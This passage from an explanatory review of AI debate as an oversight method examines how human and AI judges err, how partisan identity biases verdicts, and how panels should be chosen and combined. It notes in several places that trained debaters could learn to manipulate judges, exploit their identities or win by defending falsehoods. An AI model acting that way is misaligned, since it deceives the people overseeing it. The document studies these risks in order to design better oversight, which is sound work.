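Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised questions, partly because many have no agreed answer to score a judge against. They instead used ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. They classed a judge as "erroneous" if she held a false general belief, for instance that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft, and as "grounded" if she held the true one. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States restricted an existing supersonic market in the 1970s or that it gave up on research into creating one.

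Each of the 507 participants was assigned to one of five conditions and either read one debate or questioned one consultant. Among the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The difference between the two groups' final accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, however, and debate's advantage lies mostly in how much its judges improved.

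The changes in individual judges' answers suggest that debate did more than confuse them. Nineteen judges went from wrong to right (35% of those who were initially wrong), and only four went from right to wrong (11% of those who were initially right). Confusion alone would also have raised accuracy from 41%, by pushing it towards the 50% expected from guessing, but it would not explain why grounded judges, who started well above 50%, improved as well.

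Carro and colleagues also worked out what panels of three would have decided. They grouped people who had read the same debate and combined their separate votes, weighting them equally or by confidence.

| Who decides | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One grounded judge | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| One erroneous judge | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Panel with a grounded majority, equal votes | 66.7% | 83.3% |
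| Panel with an erroneous majority, equal votes | 19.4% | 41.7% |
| Panel with a grounded majority, weighted votes | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Panel with an erroneous majority, weighted votes | 19.4% | 44.4% |

None of the changes in the table is significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, debate more than doubled the accuracy of erroneous judges but still left them wrong more often than right, so a debater trained only on their verdicts would get more reward for defending the false statement. Voting didn't solve this, because panels with an erroneous majority did no better than a single erroneous judge. Across all 72 panels, though, accuracy rose significantly, from 43.1% to 62.5% with equal votes and from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted votes.

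Weighting the votes by confidence helped slightly because confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same sample. This relationship may not hold once debaters learn to manipulate people. Liu and colleagues found that in the detective-story debates where one side used manipulative rhetoric, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

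Discussion made judges more confident but not more accurate. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator present. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When individuals instead discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

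Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges had changed their minds about the subject or had only learned the answer to one question. They gave 89 people a debate on one statement and then asked about a different statement on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had heard debated. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, so it is only weak evidence that the correction carried over to the second statement.

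### Judges who trust the AI

A judge can also have a strong prior belief about the AI itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew that a model was usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of things to check, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

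GPT-4 was right about 75% of the questions. After doing their research, participants were right about 74% of them without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions on the list would have led a non-expert towards GPT-4's mistakes.

The results for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong are more troubling. Participants became more confident in its answer when they first saw it, which is reasonable, since an answer from a source that is right three times in four has a likelihood ratio of 3. But they became more confident again after their research, whereas someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a false claim as evidence comes in. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken that as support, although they might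 not have recognised a contradiction in unfamiliar areas of law. With only 12 such questions, a few may have had unusually misleading material online. The research did have some value, since participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

In a smaller study with an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants a single argument for each answer before the participants questioned the model. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model and 75% for the model by itself. The researchers did not test a full debate.

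A consultant that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, which is a problem for the other two experiments. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with an AI that chooses its own answer, and they know of no published test in which human judges using such a method beat a frontier model choosing its own answer. Debate would have failed this comparison in Carro and colleagues' experiment. People who had read a debate chose the right statement 57.6% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose it about 85% of the time without reading one.

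Even so, deferring to the AI is not a substitute for debate. Models did well on these questions because nobody had given them a reason to deceive. If a developer rewards an AI whenever people believe it, a judge who always defers to the AI can't correct its false claims.

### AI stand-ins for partisan people

Human judges cost money, and a large experiment needs thousands of verdicts. Researchers have therefore tried giving AI judges the beliefs and backgrounds of particular kinds of people.

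Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. GPT-4o judged 77.3% of debates correctly with these personas and 69.8% without them, compared with 70.1% for the humans. When the debaters were also told about the judge, accuracy was 78.5%, so letting them tailor their arguments to a sceptic or a believer did not reduce accuracy. But both debaters had the information, so any advantage to the dishonest debater may have been cancelled out, and neither had practised using it.

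The personas also didn't make GPT-4o judge like the people it was imitating. It reached the same verdict as its human counterpart in 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with the accuracies of the humans and the persona judges would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Most of the agreement therefore arises because both were usually right, so it is weak evidence of shared biases.

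Carro and colleagues got a very different result when they planted beliefs in AI judges. Human judges' general beliefs matched their first answers to the specific question 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI judges. For some AI judges, debate then widened the accuracy gap between those given true beliefs and those given false ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false one. The second change could be chance, but GPT-5.2's accuracy with false beliefs fell more sharply, from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

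This result resembles Taber and Lodge's, in which students became more extreme after reading both sides, but the models that stuck to their false beliefs may just have been staying in character. Their instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the judges could disagree, a judge that was the only one with the right answer switched 26% of the time, compared with 18% when it was the only one with the wrong answer. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas.

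In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models respond to political pressure as people do. They reran four experiments that had asked people's opinions on subjects such as oil drilling, fracking and tax cuts. The original researchers had varied, for example, whether participants read about party conflict or expected to have to justify their party loyalty. Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to ten models and checked whether the models' average opinions rose and fell across the conditions in the same order as people's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the highest score for any model in any experiment was 0.53. Most scores were below 0.3, and some were negative.

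Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons, because the others frequently declined to give an opinion. Pate and colleagues tried adding demographic descriptions in one of the experiments, but this didn't fix the mismatch. They acknowledge that other researchers have found something like motivated reasoning in models with personas. Pate and colleagues tested mainly small or older models. Newer ones may do better, but a more capable model could just as easily be worse at imitating someone who reasons badly.

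Models standing in for people can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), conservatives rated headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, after an AI had removed emotive and moralising words from some of them. Models given conservative profiles did the same task. The rewording made partisans more receptive to the other side's news, but the models overestimated the effect.

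The methods of simulating judges err in opposite directions. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were more accurate than the people they were imitating, while several of Carro and colleagues' were much harder to correct than real people with the same false beliefs. A researcher's conclusions about partisan judges could therefore depend on the method chosen. Simulated judges are useful for finding faults in an experiment's design before paying for human judges, but they can't yet replace human judges.

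### An experiment that would test identity

The human experiments justify some optimism about mistaken judges, but they provide little evidence about identity-protective ones. Views on COVID-19 certainly signaled group membership in the United States, though views on many of the individual claims probably didn't, and views on mirror molecules don't. In a better experiment, two debaters would argue about what the figures show in the gun-ban tables, with their randomly swapped headings. The skin cream tables would again serve as the neutral comparison.

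Half the judges would be Democrats and half Republicans, with a wide range of numeracy. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues examined numeracy together with identity, so they can't show whether an opponent's explanation helps numerate partisans most, as Ballarini and Sloman's small experiment suggested. Before the debate, each judge would give a probability for the answer and for the policy question behind it. To separate loyalty from prior belief, a few tables could be about invented products. The researchers would tell judges at random which party had endorsed each product, and explain the deception afterwards.

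The largest omission in the existing experiments is that they don't train the debaters. Debaters that follow written instructions may rely on evidence because chatbots normally argue that way. Researchers should therefore train debaters to win and save copies during training. One set of debaters could learn from the verdicts of judges from a single political party, and another from the verdicts of a mixed pool. To save human time, the researchers could train the debaters on a model's predicted verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggest, after fitting the model to several thousand real verdicts. They would then test the debaters with new human judges. For comparison, other judges would see a single AI that chooses its own answer. If judges do no better with debate than with this AI, debate adds little while the AI is honest.

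The main result would be the congeniality gap, measured before and after debate at each stage of training. If the gap shrinks with untrained debaters and stays small with trained ones, an honest debater can persuade partisan judges. If the gap shrinks at first but widens as training continues, especially for debaters trained with judges from one party, the debaters have probably learned to exploit judges' identities, and the transcripts should show how.

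Such an experiment is affordable. If each judge heard eight debates, half of them with a congenial answer, researchers would need about 400 judges for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the gap between trained and untrained debaters. They would need about 1,600 to test whether a change of that size depends on numeracy. Debates in Rahman and colleagues' experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and they paid roughly $16 an hour for their screening survey. At those rates, 1,600 judges would cost a little under $40,000, excluding fees and the cost of training the debaters.

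Experiments that use tables with a correct reading still leave out the questions for which developers most need debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used subjective questions, but the judge was an AI, and without right answers the researchers could measure only which arguments persuaded it. Some questions can be scored later. For example, judges could hear debates about next year's crime figures, and researchers could score their verdicts once the government publishes the figures.

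Questions of value can never be scored that way, but researchers can still test the verdicts for bias. They could show two groups of judges the same debate about the minimum wage and change only which party supposedly supports each side. If the verdicts change with the labels, the judges are responding to the party as well as the argument. That wouldn't show which verdict was right, and some judges might reasonably treat the position of a party they trust as evidence. But a developer could see how much of the reward depends on the label.

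## Choosing and combining judges

Whatever debaters learn to do, the developer still decides who judges them and how to turn several verdicts into one.

### Screening for skill or for disposition

Numeracy is easy to test and hard to fake, but if Stagnaro and colleagues are right, hiring judges for it improves accuracy without reducing bias. The congeniality gap in their sample remained even after they controlled for prior beliefs. Education is a cruder screen and looks no more promising, given how far apart educated liberals and conservatives are on climate change. To reduce bias, a developer might select for a disposition, meaning how people tend to think rather than how well they can.

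Judges could be chosen for science curiosity, the desire to seek out scientific information for pleasure. Kahan, Landrum and colleagues (2017) argue in *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* that it counteracts political bias. According to PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*, the researchers tested people by showing them clips from science documentaries and a celebrity gossip show, and recording how interested they said they were, how long they watched and whether they looked for more.

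The Cultural Cognition Project reports that disagreement about risks such as climate change and fracking widens with knowledge of science but not with curiosity, and that more curious people on both sides shift their views in the same direction. But curious Democrats and Republicans could still be as far apart as incurious ones.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which participants chose one of two news stories by its headline. One story accepted human-caused climate change and the other cast doubt on it, and the researchers varied which headline promised a surprise. People low in curiosity mostly picked the story that suited their politics. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, moderately curious people were 32 percentage points (±19) more likely than incurious ones to pick the story that went against their politics. PBS gives a 62% chance that a conservative Republican of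 above-average curiosity would choose the story accepting climate change. It gives a 44% chance that a moderately curious liberal Democrat would choose the sceptical one, so those liberals still leaned towards their own side's story.

The experiment varied the headlines but not people's curiosity, so some other trait of curious people could explain the result. It also measured what people chose to read, a choice debate judges don't have. Nobody checked whether the readers changed their minds.

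A later preregistered study by Dawson et al. (2024) examined a skill closer to a judge's task, telling reliable evidence from unreliable. Curiosity and several other traits and attitudes were more closely related to this skill than numerical ability was. But someone can be good at this in general and still resist reliable evidence when it counts against her own group. The full curiosity test also takes a long time, though *Reducing the Administrative Demands of the Science Curiosity Scale (SCS)* (Kahan, Motta and colleagues, 2019) offers two ways to shorten it.

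### Open-minded people and their convictions

Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to consider opinions and evidence that contradict one's beliefs, and to take time to reflect before reaching a conclusion. It sounds like an ideal trait for a debate judge. Psychologists measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". People who score as more open-minded do better on many kinds of reasoning problem, often even after controlling for intelligence, and are less inclined to believe in conspiracy theories or the paranormal.

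People who score high on actively open-minded thinking don't seem to be any less partisan. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) review 25 years of work with their own version of the scale and conclude that it fails to predict who avoids myside bias, the habit of treating evidence in ways that favour what one wants to be true. They call this disconcerting, since avoiding that bias is close to what the trait means.

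Their review covers three studies that bear on political judgement:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and Corbin (2016) | Liberals' and conservatives' views on climate change | Further apart among the more open-minded |
| Stenhouse and colleagues (2018) | Ideological differences in climate attitudes | No significant change with open-mindedness |
| Eichmeier and Stenhouse (2019) | Ratings of how strong arguments were | Bias unrelated to open-mindedness |

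All three studies are correlational. Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, objected that using open-minded thinking to defend a favoured position contradicts its definition. Stenhouse and colleagues did not reproduce the extra division, but they also found no sign that open-mindedness narrowed the division. Eichmeier and Stenhouse's result is the most relevant to debate because their participants had to evaluate arguments.

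The questionnaire may be part of the problem. Someone who agrees that people should revise their beliefs when the evidence changes may be thinking of a preference for Pepsi over Coke rather than a conviction. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that setting aside a conviction is far harder than setting aside a first impression in a reasoning puzzle.

A newer survey by the same two researchers is more encouraging. Dolan (2026), in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, reports that among 682 Americans, people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking tended to reject nine weakly supported claims written to appeal to liberals, while liberals tended to accept them. The survey included no similar claims written to appeal to conservatives, and rejecting an exaggerated claim is easier than accepting a sound but unwelcome one.

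Screening for this trait would also make the pool more liberal, since the trait's correlation with liberalism is around 0.35. If a developer hired the top-scoring half of a population split evenly between liberals and conservatives, about 61% of the judges would be liberal (assuming the trait and liberalism both follow a bell curve). Setting separate cut-offs for liberals and conservatives would avoid this.

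Debate organizers may be able to encourage open-minded thinking in judges instead of selecting for it. *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which a brief message promoting open-minded thinking made people less likely to believe false information. *Teach a Person to Think* (Biddlestone, Maertens and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar benefit. Such a message would be easy to show before a debate, but getting better at spotting falsehoods doesn't necessarily make a person fairer to the other side.

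Stanovich and Toplak point out in their review that people who are very biased on one subject tend not to be very biased on another. The bias seems to depend more on the belief than on the person. If so, a developer might do better to look for judges who have no conviction about the question being debated, such as Swedes for a debate about American gun law, than for people who are unbiased in general. That would help with issues already known to be divisive, but the nanotechnology experiment suggests that a new subject can divide people as soon as they read about it.

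### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for using several judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an odd number n of judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If p is above one half, P climbs towards 1 as the panel grows. If p is below one half, P sinks towards 0, and every extra pair of judges makes the panel worse.

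In the toy model of debate training, each judge picked the truth 69% of the time without an identity appeal. With one, the figure was 40% for matching judges, whose group favours the false answer, and 88% for opposed judges. For a panel of seven:

| Panel | Majority right |
|---|---|
| No appeal | 86% |
| Appeal, seven matching judges | 29% |
| Appeal, four matching and three opposed | 75% |
| Appeal, three matching and four opposed | 88% |

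The appeal makes a good panel usually wrong, even though each judge is still often right. Enlarging the one-sided panel to 25 reduces its accuracy to 15%. A panel of 13 matching and 12 opposed judges would be right about 94% of the time, because their average accuracy is above one half. With these figures, a very large panel would nearly always be right as long as fewer than about 79% of its members were matching judges. Including a sizeable minority of opposed judges therefore matters more than exact balance.

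These calculations assume that, apart from the appeal, the judges make their mistakes independently. But real judges watch the same debate, and a persuasive lie may mislead most of them at once. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this problem in AI judges by taking repeated votes from the same model and estimating the correlation between its errors, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. For one family of models, the correlation was at least 0.94, and using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

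Human judges should be less alike than copies of one model, but even a moderate correlation between them would substantially reduce a panel's accuracy. Under the formula that Yang and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.25 would cut the seven judges' accuracy from 86% to 75%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human panels on which most members started with a false belief did no better than a single judge who started with one.

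### Like-minded people who compare answers

Judges could also see one another's answers before settling on their own. In "The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds", Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) found that this helped even in groups from a single party, whose members might be expected to reinforce one another's bias.

Researchers asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants answered in single-party groups and could revise their answers after seeing those of other members. According to *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), each party had twelve such groups and four control groups, and the researchers paid participants for accuracy. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual answers became 35%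 more accurate after the exchange. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither party had seen the other's.

A simple model shows how a group can improve when all its members err in the same direction. Each person's new estimate is

a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of the others' estimates,

where a is the weight they give their own answer. Suppose the truth is 10 and three partisans guess 12, 20 and 28, an average of 20. If everyone uses a = 0.5, the guesses become 18, 20 and 22, and the average stays put. If the most accurate person is surer of herself and uses a = 0.9, she moves only to 13.2, and the average falls to 18.4.

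People do behave a little like this. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2025) found that people with larger initial errors in Becker and colleagues' second experiment gave their own answers slightly less weight (correlations between −0.12 and −0.19).

The example also shows why the finding may not help a debate judge much. If the question had been whether the number was above 15, two of the three partisans would have said yes both before and after comparing answers. Their estimates improved, but the majority verdict would still have been wrong. The participants also exchanged only numbers, while judges who discuss a debate would repeat its arguments to one another. Finally, a developer can't pay judges for accuracy when nobody knows the answer.

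Other research is less encouraging about like-minded groups. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated agents whose only goal was accuracy but who had to estimate how far to trust their sources. The agents still polarized, and they polarized more in larger networks. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) simulated agents who passed on individual pieces of evidence. When they communicated mainly with similar agents, the ability to share a lot of evidence harmed those who most needed accurate information. These simulations show only that such outcomes are possible, but they are possible even when nobody is protecting an identity.

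The results with people are mixed, for reasons researchers partly understand. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Whether social influence helped depended on how the first guesses were distributed and how much a few people dominated the network. A developer seldom knows in advance how first guesses on a new question will be distributed.

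The form in which people share their judgments also matters. *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020) compared groups whose members shared yes-or-no verdicts on news stories with groups whose members shared probabilities. Partisan differences persisted in the yes-or-no groups but shrank significantly in the groups that shared probabilities. No yes-or-no group became more accurate on terrorism, while the two formats worked equally well on health. Sharing probabilities is an easy improvement to make, since a developer may want them from debate judges anyway.

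People in a politically mixed group don't necessarily listen to each other. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people sought help with a non-political task from those who shared their politics, even when others were more accurate. However, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors produced better articles than moderate or one-sided teams. But Wikipedia's editors choose what they work on and can keep revising it, whereas a panel delivers a single verdict. Discussion made Carro and colleagues' human judges more confident but no more accurate. It therefore seems safest to collect each judge's probability privately, and to leave party labels off if judges later see one another's answers.

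### What a balanced panel costs

Whoever assembles a panel must decide which identities to balance and how many seats to give each group, and any choice will look partisan to somebody. Party is the obvious identity to balance in the United States, but it would have missed much of the bias about refugees in Sweden, and other debates may divide people by religion or class. A panel of seven can split four to three on each of several divisions, but four two-way divisions make sixteen combinations, too many for seven judges to represent. Seats are also hard to allocate fairly. If three parties have 45%, 40% and 15% of the vote, equal representation greatly favours the smallest, while proportional representation gives it one judge in seven.

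A balanced panel can also be wrong. Its members may share a mistake that has nothing to do with party, such as the arithmetic shortcuts that misled most participants in the original gun-ban experiment. A balanced panel can also do worse than a one-party panel when one group is right on a given question. Seven opposed judges in the example would pick the truth more than 99% of the time, so replacing some of them with matching judges would make the panel less accurate. But the developer can't tell in advance which group will be right. If the truth suits each group half the time, a one-party panel is right on about 64% of questions and a mixed panel on about 81%.

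The average hides cases where the better-informed side loses the vote. On the panel of four matching and three opposed judges, all three opposed judges choose the truth but the four matching judges all outvote them in about 9% of debates. A developer could choose to accept a verdict only when most judges in each group agree with it. With these numbers, the panel would then reach a verdict in only 19% of debates, and about 90% of those verdicts would be right. The developer could not train on the other 81%, which on real questions would probably include many of the disputes that the panel was meant to settle.
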